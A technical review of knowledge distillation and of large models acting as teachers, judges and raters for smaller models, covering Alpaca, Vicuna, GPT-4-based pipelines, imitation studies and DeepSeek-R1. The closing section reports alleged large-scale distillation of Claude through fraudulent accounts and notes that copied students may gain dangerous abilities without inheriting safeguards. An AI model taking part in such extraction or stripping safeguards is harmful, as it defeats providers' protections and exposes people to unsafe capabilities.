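# Foundation models as teachers, judges and raters of other models: the evidence and the assumptions

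## How does one model teach, judge and rate another?

Developers often train a small language model to reproduce a large model's answers to a long list of instructions, then have the large model grade the small one's work. The large model is typically a foundation model, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defined as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is generally self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model predicts the next word of a text. The paper's examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3. The meaning of "broad" is still vague. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that data are broad if they bear on many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a crawl of the web but not a set of weather records. It also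 acknowledged that no definition it had tried was fully satisfying. GPT-4 and its successors count as foundation models under any version of the definition.

A foundation model can serve a small model, the student, in three roles. As a teacher, it writes answers that developers train the student to reproduce. As a judge, it decides which of several answers is best, or whether an answer is acceptable. As a rater, it gives a single answer or training example a numerical score. Judging and rating record different information. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) gives the example of two answers to a question about smelly gym shoes, one richer in ideas and the other more concise. A reader may reasonably prefer either, and a vote does not show which quality decided it. HELM Instruct therefore uses separate scores for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

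Most developers who use a foundation model in these ways do not own it and have only black-box access, which means that they send it text through an interface and get text back. They cannot see its weights (the numbers set during training), its training data or, usually, the full list of probabilities it computes for each next word. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as examples of closed models where outsiders can learn only from the output.

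### Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT-4

The practice took its present form within 25 days in the spring of 2023. On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 had been used to produce training data for a smaller model. The researchers started from 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, and prompted text-davinci-003 to produce more like them. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, an already trained model with seven billion parameters, by training it further on these data. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from the student, Alpaca, with answers from its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003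 won 89. The team restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group drawn from several American universities, fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website. ChatGPT was therefore the teacher, though nobody had questioned it for that purpose. The new element was the scoring, which LMSYS gave to GPT-4, then two weeks old. GPT-4 generated test questions in eight categories, LMSYS kept ten from each, and GPT-4 then scored the answers of two chatbots at a time out of ten. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with a footnote calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Soon afterwards, Zheng and colleagues, from the same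 group, and Liu and colleagues measured how closely such verdicts and scores match those of people.

A week after Vicuna, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, used GPT-4 as teacher, judge and rater in one pipeline. The paper is still the clearest example of how these roles fit together, because every stage is simple and relies on the same model. It is old, however, and its student model is tiny by present standards. Peng, Li and colleagues marked it as work in progress and never posted a second version.

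### Teaching

Peng and colleagues reused the 52,000 Alpaca instructions but replaced each old answer with one from GPT-4, of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They fine-tuned a student model, LLaMA 7B, on this English set using Alpaca's training schedule. Since the instructions and the schedule stayed the same, differences between the new student and Alpaca should come mostly from the change of teacher. For a second student, they had ChatGPT translate the instructions into Chinese and collected Chinese answers from GPT-4.

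Fine-tuning on answers works token by token. At each position the student computes a probability for every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights so as to raise the probability of the token that GPT-4 actually wrote. For an instruction x and an answer y the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

−Σ log p(y_j | x, y_1 … y_(j−1)),

where p is the student's probability for the token at position j and the sum runs over the whole answer. Nothing in the formula refers to how sure GPT-4 was of any token or what it nearly wrote instead.

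Distillation, the general name for training a student on a teacher's outputs, originally used exactly that missing information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a classifier's wrong answers carry knowledge too. An image model may give a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot, and the ratio tells a student something about how the teacher sorts the world. To make such small numbers count, Hinton and colleagues softened them with a temperature T. If z_i is the raw score that the network gives to class i, the probability of that class becomes

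q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For instance, raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give the three classes probabilities of about 95%, 5% and less than 1% at T = 1, and 52%, 29% and 19% at T = 5. The student then learns to match all the softened probabilities.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network (the student) also learned to match the softened probabilities of the large one (the teacher), it made 74 errors. Hinton and colleagues then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one number, a bias that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a three looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

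A language model spreads its probability over every possible sentence, so the teacher's full distribution is too large for a student to match directly. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared two ways around this in machine translation. In the word-level method, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In the sequence-level method, the teacher translates each training sentence, and the student trains on the most probable translation the teacher's search finds, as if a person had written it. This discards nearly all of the teacher's distribution, since a single such translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German-to-English system. Yet the sequence-level students did better than the word-level students from English to German, and about equally well from Thai to English. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually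 Greener?* (2026) still lists these two methods as the standard families in machine translation.

Black-box access allows only sequence-level distillation, and Peng and colleagues used a rougher form of it. They sampled one answer per instruction from GPT-4 at temperature 1, which draws answers in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them, instead of searching for the most probable answer. Kim and Rush note that the loss on sampled answers, averaged over many draws, equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution. A single draw per instruction gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of that average.

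The noise matters most where the teacher is unsure. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Suppose a teacher puts 70% on Dodoma, 25% on Dar es Salaam and 5% on other answers (invented figures). A student with access to these probabilities learns that the answer is probably Dodoma and that Dar es Salaam is a plausible alternative. A black-box student sees only one answer, with no sign of the teacher's uncertainty, and that answer is wrong 30% of the time.

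How much a student loses without the teacher's probabilities depends on the setting. *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance* (2025) compared methods on five sets of instructions, and several standard methods with access to the probabilities beat plain training on the teacher's text. Even with access, matching probabilities is difficult when teacher and student cut text into different tokens, as Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The two lists of probabilities then cover vocabularies that overlap only in part, and they often refer to different points in the text, so a developer cannot compare them entry by entry.

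### Rating, and the loss that turns scores into a model

For the second role, Peng and colleagues gathered answers to the same instruction from GPT-4 itself, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and OPT-IML, an openly released model from Meta. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and they turned the scores into pairs. K answers yield up to K(K−1)/2 pairs. Three answers scored 9, 7 and 4, for example, yield three pairs: 9 over 7, 9 over 4 and 7 over 4. Two answers with equal scores yield no pair.

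The pairs served to train a reward model, a network that reads an instruction and an answer and puts out a single number r(x, y). Peng and colleagues built theirs from a version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_high) − r(x, y_low) ),

where y_high is the answer with GPT-4's higher score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) squeezes any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. One can read σ(d) as the probability that the first answer beats the second, an idea that Bradley and Terry put forward in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign. Taken literally, that would train the reward model to prefer the worse answer.)

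Suppose the reward model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, σ(−1.5) would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss is also steeper when the pair is in the wrong order, with a slope of about 0.82 compared with 0.18 for the right order, so training pushes the score difference more than four times as strongly when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

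The loss uses only the order of GPT-4's scores, so a pair scored 9 and 8 counts as much as a pair scored 9 and 2, even if the one-point gap is noise. The loss also depends only on differences between rewards for answers to the same instruction, so the reward model's scores have no fixed zero. A reward of 2.0 on one question need not mean better work than a reward of 1.0 on another.

The same loss is used today with other kinds of pairs. Chi and colleagues train a scoring network alongside the student, always teaching it to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student trains to raise its score, so it has to write answers that the network cannot tell from the teacher's. Peng and colleagues used their reward model only to rank five answers that the finished student had produced to the same question, not to train the student. They named reinforcement learning on machine feedback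 as the natural next step.

### Judging the student

For the third role, Peng and colleagues borrowed Vicuna's 80 questions and method. GPT-4 read two chatbots' answers to each question and scored both from 1 to 10. Peng and colleagues then added up each chatbot's points, to a maximum of 800, and reported the total as a percentage of its opponent's. GPT-4 was working as a judge here, despite the scores, because the result compares two models. On this measure, the student, with 7 billion parameters, did better than Alpaca and an untuned LLaMA, each with 13 billion, but worse than GPT-4.

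Peng and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, compare answers from the student taught by GPT-4 and from Alpaca. The workers judged answers to 252 everyday instructions for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On helpfulness, the student won 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca 19.74%, leaving 26.14% for ties. On honesty and harmlessness, ties were the most common result, and Alpaca won slightly more votes than the student.

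People found the stronger teacher's student much more helpful but no more truthful. Length may explain part of the gain in helpfulness, since GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than the old ones and a longer answer easily looks more helpful. The truthfulness result could mean that the new student was no more accurate, or that the hired workers could not tell, since a worker who does not know the capital of Tanzania will probably call two confident answers about it a tie.

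More surprisingly, the workers found the student similar to its teacher, GPT-4, on all three criteria. Peng and colleagues concluded that learning from GPT-4's data can lead to "very comparable performance", although GPT-4's own grading had shown a gap between the two models.

The paper also uses ROUGE-L, a measure that doesn't rely on judgments from GPT-4 or the workers. It counts how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the answer under test. On 9,000 items from a public collection, Alpaca had the best average, ahead of both the student and GPT-4. Peng and colleagues explain that the student and GPT-4 often gave the right short answer but added friendly extra words, which lowers the overlap, and that they scored higher than Alpaca where the reference answers were longer. This explanation is plausible, and it also shows why researchers were so ready to use models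 as judges, since a measure that ranks Alpaca above GPT-4 for being terse is not much use for evaluating chatbots.

### Where the design is circular

GPT-4 wrote the answers the student model learned from, then graded the student. If GPT-4 gets a date wrong or favors tidy lists, the student learns the same error or preference, and GPT-4 is poorly equipped to mark it down.

The process is also circular in smaller ways. GPT-4 scored its own answers among those used for the reward model. Peng and colleagues then checked the reward model by having GPT-4 grade the answers the reward model had ranked first, second and so on, and they took the matching order as a sign that the feedback data were valuable. But a model fitted to GPT-4's scores ought to agree with GPT-4. The match shows that a model of 1.3 billion parameters can imitate those scores, not whether the scores were good. The 80 questions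 had also come from GPT-4, by way of LMSYS.

The workers had no part in this circularity, and they also rated the student well above Alpaca on helpfulness, so that finding has independent support. The comparison between the student and GPT-4 is less clear, because GPT-4 reported a gap that the workers did not see. This could be because GPT-4 favours its own answers, because it is a more discerning judge than the workers, or because it graded harder questions, since it graded the 80 questions while the workers voted on the 252 instructions. The paper offers no way to choose between these explanations.

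Researchers have since used separate models as teacher and judge. In experiments by Chi and colleagues at Microsoft in November 2025, GPT-5-Chat wrote 200,000 answers to train students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o graded the students. Both models come from OpenAI. GPT-4o first wrote a reference answer, then scored the student's answer against it from 1 to 10. The tests again included the old sets of 252 and 80 questions. The researchers also used GPT-4o's scores before the final grading to choose among the versions of each student saved during training. They kept the version with the highest score, provided its answers were of acceptable length.

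The best student, a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, scored 52.1 on the main test, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. This may not mean that the student caught up with its teacher, because on the 80 questions GPT-4o gave GPT-5-Chat 49.9 and gave the same Qwen model 50.0 before it had learned anything from GPT-5-Chat. Either the two were equally good on those questions or GPT-4o could not tell them apart. Human annotators confirmed that the paper's new training method beats the usual one, with more than half the comparisons won and under 30% lost in almost every case. But they only compared students with other students, so the claim that a student caught up with GPT-5-Chat rests on GPT-4o's scores alone.

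### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test whether a model's verdicts can be trusted by comparing them with people's. Peng and colleagues could not have done this, because the workers and GPT-4 marked different questions. When people and a model mark the same material, researchers mostly use a few measures to compare their verdicts.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to misread because it depends on how the researchers treat ties and rises when one verdict is common. Suppose two judges each pick model A in 90% of cases and model B in the rest. If they choose without looking at the answers, they will both pick A in 81% of cases and both pick B in 1%, so they will agree in 82%.

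Chance correction removes this floor. The usual form, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e the rate expected from chance. If the two judges agree in 85% of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 85% here is a poor result. Had each judge picked A only half the time, the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

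Rank correlation applies when the output is an order or a score. Spearman's coefficient compares each item's place in two rankings and runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If a model ranks five chatbots as people do but swaps two neighbours, the coefficient is 0.9. Such a figure is little evidence of accuracy on single verdicts. A judge that is often wrong about individual answers may still put the chatbots in the right order, because errors in different directions cancel out over many questions.

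Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same material, such as on a second run or with the two answers in the opposite order. One can measure it without knowing any right answers. Validity is how well the verdict measures the quality it is meant to measure. Checking it requires something outside the judge, such as ground truth (a correct answer established without the model under test) or careful human experts. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable but useless on most questions of fact. LMSYS saw this difference early on, when GPT-4 gave relatively consistent scores with detailed explanations but was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks".

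### Five assumptions

A developer who uses a foundation model's answers as training data and its grades as evaluation results relies on five assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The teacher's answers are right. Peng and colleagues describe no step that checks the 52,000 answers against ground truth, and the loss rewards the student for reproducing a mistake exactly as it rewards it for reproducing a fact.

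2. Copying the answers passes on ability. A student might instead learn the layout, the tone and the confident opening sentence, and produce them just as fluently on questions that it cannot answer.

3. Verdicts follow quality. Judges and raters see the text of an answer, and text has many features besides being correct or useful, length and order of presentation among them.

4. The judge's errors are independent of the student's. Say that a student is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and that the judge cannot recognise the right answer on 10 in 100. If the two sets of questions are unrelated, about 2 wrong answers get past the judge. If the judge is also the teacher and the student has copied its mistakes, all 10 may get past.

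5. Verdicts stay sound when a student is trained on them. Picking the best of five finished answers, as Peng and colleagues did, puts little strain on a reward model. Training moves the student, over thousands of steps, towards whatever scores well, and that may include answers unlike any that the rater saw when it gave its scores.

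## Does a student gain its teacher's abilities or only its manner?

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the idea that a small model can gain most of a large model's ability by training on a few tens of thousands of its answers, and they mostly rejected it. Earlier results had seemed to support the idea. Alpaca tied with its teacher in a blind comparison, and hired workers found the student of Peng and colleagues about as good as GPT-4.

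Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, trained students on ChatGPT's output. They had people compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's, and they also tested the students on questions with known answers. The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. All of these models are far behind those of 2026, so their scores are out of date, but the paper still matters because the two kinds of measurement gave opposite results.

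### Broad imitation of ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues gathered public conversations with ChatGPT. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, the website that had supplied Vicuna's training data. Another 27,000 answers came from a published collection that pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and 10,000 exchanges came from chatbots on Discord servers. The requests were varied, so repetitive data cannot explain the study's results. On a measure of shared wording, the average request scored 8% against its nearest neighbour in the set, compared with 61% in an older, similarly sized collection of instructions.

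In the human comparison, 71 Mechanical Turk workers judged answers to 255 new requests. Each request came with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, in random order. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues write that they were "initially surprised" by the quality of the answers, because LLaMA often failed to follow instructions without this training.

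The tests covered general knowledge and exam questions (MMLU), short factual questions (Natural Questions), programming (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). On all of them, the students trained on the broad set did no better than plain LLaMA, and on some they did worse. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers did not help, but starting from a larger model improved scores on every test and also raised the ratings from people.

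The students learned ChatGPT's manner very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a student trained on 150 million tokens also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA and 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The correlation in length between the student's answers and ChatGPT's was 0.62, compared with −0.11 for plain LLaMA and 0.67 between two answers from ChatGPT.

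One example in the paper shows how little this guarantees. The question is how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on REINFORCE, an older one. ChatGPT's answer and the student's both open with an overview, continue with a numbered list of differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, but the student's includes the false claim that REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action.

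A worker with no training in the subject would struggle to catch that. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed programming questions from the human comparison because such workers could not judge them reliably, which left out a field where the students were clearly weak. But the workers' lack of expertise was not the only problem, since GPT-4's verdicts on the same requests followed the same trends, with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

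### Why narrow imitation did better

Gudibande and colleagues also report a success in the same paper. They asked ChatGPT to write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on examples from Natural Questions, and trained students on these alone. For a second narrow training set, ChatGPT summarised 200,000 passages from a collection of online posts, and the students then had to summarise news articles.

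| Student | Training data | Natural Questions (accuracy, %) | News summaries (word overlap with reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

On the factual questions, narrow training closed about a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the 7-billion-parameter model and nearly two thirds for the 13-billion-parameter model. Broad training widened the gap for both.

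Gudibande and colleagues explain the difference mainly by coverage. ChatGPT's abilities come from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web, and the imitation data might be a thousandth the size of the pre-training data. If the imitation data is spread across everything ChatGPT can do, almost none of it covers any one subject, so imitation works much better when all the data is about one kind of question.

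Coverage cannot fully explain the gain, though, because 6,000 questions contain at most a few thousand facts, and most test questions are about other facts. More likely, LLaMA had already learned many of the answers in pre-training, and the narrow set taught it to give them in a word or two when asked. Gudibande and colleagues share this general view of fine-tuning, that it trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. The view also explains why the larger student gained more, since it had more knowledge to extract.

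The scoring may also affect these results, because Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected wording. A student trained on chatty conversations may put the right name in a friendly sentence and score nothing. In the work of Peng and colleagues, extra words in GPT-4's answers lowered its overlap scores in a similar way. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests like this. The fall from 17 to 10 may therefore overstate what the broad student lost, and the rise to 22 may overstate what the narrow student learned. ChatGPT wrote the narrow set by imitating examples from the benchmark's own validation questions, so the narrow student trained on questions very similar to those in the test.

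In summarization, by contrast, broad data helped the 7-billion-parameter model almost as much as narrow data did (28.7 against 29.2). That makes sense because the article already contains the facts, so a student that learns to write a compact, orderly paragraph has learned much of the task.

If fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the student already has, then training on answers from a much better teacher can do harm. Suppose ChatGPT can correctly name who scored the winning goal in an old cup final and LLaMA can't. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answer still trains LLaMA to give that name. This doesn't teach LLaMA how to find out who scored, but it can teach it to answer such questions with a confident name. Gudibande and colleagues did not test this argument separately. They took it from earlier writers, who concluded that it may be better not to imitate a stronger model on facts at all.

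"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" notes that ChatGPT's training data may have contained questions from the tests, which would inflate the gap between ChatGPT and the models trained to imitate it. The paper also acknowledges that it tried only the simplest method, training on finished answers. A developer could also use ChatGPT's judgments or choose the training questions more carefully.

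### A gain in knowledge that GPT-4 barely scored

The group behind Vicuna reported the same split between manner and knowledge a few weeks later. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT conversation and tested each version on MT-Bench and MMLU. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each of the 160 answers out of ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%.

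| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (GPT-4's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | | 86.4 | 8.99 |

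Training LLaMA-7B on the smallest Vicuna set, 3,000 selected conversations, more than doubled the score GPT-4 gave it but added only about two points on the exam. Using 77 times as much data then added nearly ten points on the exam and 0.05 to GPT-4's rating. A developer who looked only at GPT-4's ratings would have concluded that the extra data were wasted.

Other rows show the same pattern. LLaMA-13B beat LLaMA-7B by almost 12 points on MMLU but got a slightly lower score from GPT-4, presumably because neither model could hold a conversation. Alpaca-7B did better on MMLU than the smallest Vicuna, which had about the same amount of training, but GPT-4 scored Alpaca 1.4 points lower. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can quickly learn "a style preferred by GPT-4" from a small set of good conversations. Large differences in ability do show up in GPT-4's scores, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4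 itself both finished well ahead of every student.

Zheng and colleagues found that more ShareGPT data steadily raised MMLU scores, while Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement from very similar data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of data with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and stopped at 150 million tokens. Zheng and colleagues went to 370 million, and their own 13-billion model gained only about 5 points. Their 7-billion model made the large gain, starting only ten points above guessing and ending level with plain LLaMA-13B. Perhaps the conversations contained knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Fine-tuning may also have taught it the multiple-choice format, so that its score better reflected what it had already learned. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does rule out the claim that imitation never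 improves anything except style.

### Students that learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, provided stronger evidence that ability can pass from teacher to student. It describes a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and a family of small student models trained on those chains.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes the successful tries more likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded each solution, mainly for a correct final answer, which it could check against ground truth. Training then used the value

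A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Solutions with a positive A became more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right one earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then A is about 1.7 for the right ones and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its solutions grew longer and began to include checks, revisions and alternative approaches. DeepSeek then added more rounds of training to make the reasoning readable, producing R1, the teacher.

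According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek made the students by having R1 solve a large set of problems, keeping the correct solutions and fine-tuning openly available Qwen and Llama models on them. The students ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set for the Qwen students at about 800,000 samples. This stage used no reinforcement learning, only the same token-by-token loss used to train Alpaca.

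DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to smaller models, and it reports that the distilled students did better. This is the developer's account of its own attempts, and a better training recipe for small models might narrow the difference. But the advantage is hard to attribute to manner, because a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score on a mathematics problem with one right answer.

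*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for DeepSeek's result. It compares models by coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. By that measure, reinforcement learning made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not enable it to solve new ones. A student of R1, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved problems that its base model could not. The comparison included only one distilled student, so it doesn't establish how often distillation has this effect.

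The formula for A explains the limit. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 10 attempts will find at least one correct solution among 16 about 81% of the time. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.16%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the bottleneck for small models as "exploration, not representation". A teacher's solution lets the student train on a successful path that it would almost never have found itself.

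### Why a chain of reasoning may teach more than an answer

A student that trains only on the answer to 17 × 24 learns to connect one question with one number, 408. If it trains on the working, it learns that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, that the two add up to 408, and perhaps that it can check the result by dividing by 24. Each step is easy and recurs in thousands of other calculations, whereas a fact such as the name of a goalscorer can't be reused in this way.

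A student trained on its teacher's working also writes out steps of its own when it meets a new problem, and each token can draw on the ones before it. A student that has learned to answer immediately has to work out the answer without those steps.

Two features of DeepSeek's data helped as well. The problems had answers that a program could check, so DeepSeek could discard the teacher's failures, which neither Peng and colleagues nor Gudibande and colleagues did with their general conversations. The dataset was also much larger. If its 800,000 samples averaged only 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), they would total 1.6 billion tokens, over ten times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used.

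Such a student might still only write text that looks like reasoning. A model can easily learn to write "wait, let me check that" without checking anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that distilled students can handle new types of problem to some extent, which suggests that they have learned more than the style of reasoning, but it cites no particular experiment. Correct answers to unfamiliar problems are the right kind of evidence, though, and they were missing in 2023.

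These results are more consistent with the Berkeley findings than they first appear. DeepSeek's students were trained mainly on mathematics, code and similar tasks, which is closer to narrow imitation on a very large scale than to copying everything a chatbot can do. The students also started from much better base models than the first LLaMA. The results don't show that a small student can learn all the facts a large teacher knows.

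### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

The most capable model may not be the best teacher, because a teacher's answers are useful only if the student can learn from them. A solution that leaves out several steps may suit a large student but be too hard for a small one to learn from. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, calls the question contested. Some of the earlier studies he reviews found that a teacher's fit to the task predicts the student's gains better than the teacher's benchmark scores do. Others found that students do worse once the teacher exceeds an optimal size, or that reasoning teachers pass on a habit of overthinking simple questions.

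Chaganti's own experiment trained a very small student, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, on the everyday task of reading a news article and producing a short summary and five labels, such as its tone and urgency. The three teachers were the 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and a commercial service using a model with 120 billion parameters. Each teacher supplied training data based on the same 401 articles, and a panel of three models from other companies judged the results on 93 new ones.

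The reasoning teacher's students wrote the best summaries, which closed 58% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher. The ordinary Llama teacher's students wrote summaries no better than the untrained model's. Both teachers derive from Llama 3.1 and have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Chaganti trained the students only on final answers, without any reasoning, so whatever they gained must have come from the finished summaries.

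Some of what the students gained was certainly manner. The judges' checklist included the summary's length, opening and tone as well as its faithfulness to the article. The students closed 92% of the gap on length but only 12% on faithfulness. Three years after the Berkeley paper, and with a reasoning model as teacher, students still picked up the form of a good answer much faster than its accuracy.

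On the 22 shortest articles, which gave a summariser little to work with, the order of the teachers reversed. The reasoning teacher's students invented details, so they stayed faithful to the text only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary teacher's students. The difference is not statistically reliable, and Chaganti treats it only as a hint. The largest teacher was best at teaching its student to use a wider variety of labels, but its service also generated extra training examples, which may explain the result better than its size does.

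No person checked the summaries in this experiment, and it did not test whether the judges could spot a plausible invented detail. Showing the untrained model two or three examples in its prompt, which takes far fewer resources than distillation, came close on summaries, scoring only 4.9 points below the reasoning teacher's students. The student is attractive in practice partly because it is fast, taking 0.8 seconds per article against its teacher's 39. Developers can choose a teacher better by comparing students' results on the task at hand than by relying on the teachers' ranking.

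### The dispute over copying Claude

By 2026, distillation had become a trade policy issue. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms by training on output from its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported for CNN that OpenAI had made similar allegations about DeepSeek and others to a committee of the US Congress earlier that month.

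Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, used Claude to judge outputs and to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers. If Anthropic is right, these companies used Claude as teacher, judge and rater, the combination that Peng and colleagues had tried with GPT-4 three years earlier.

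The September figures are also much larger. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about 2,900 times the number of answers in Alpaca's training set. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be around 150 billion tokens, or a thousand times the largest set in the Berkeley experiments. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that broad imitation would need a dataset closer in size to those used for pre-training, and doubted whether anyone could or should collect one. Collection on this scale would weaken that objection, although nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges were used for training.

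Anthropic says it found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. This goes well beyond the Berkeley result, where students improved only on the kind of task they had practised. The results from DeepSeek's students make the claim plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures with it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells access to Claude and cites distillation as an argument for the chip export controls it supports.

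It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to such students. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic when trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, partly because the students learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Both can be true, because a student can copy refusals only if its training data contain some, and a collection of coding tasks probably contains very few.

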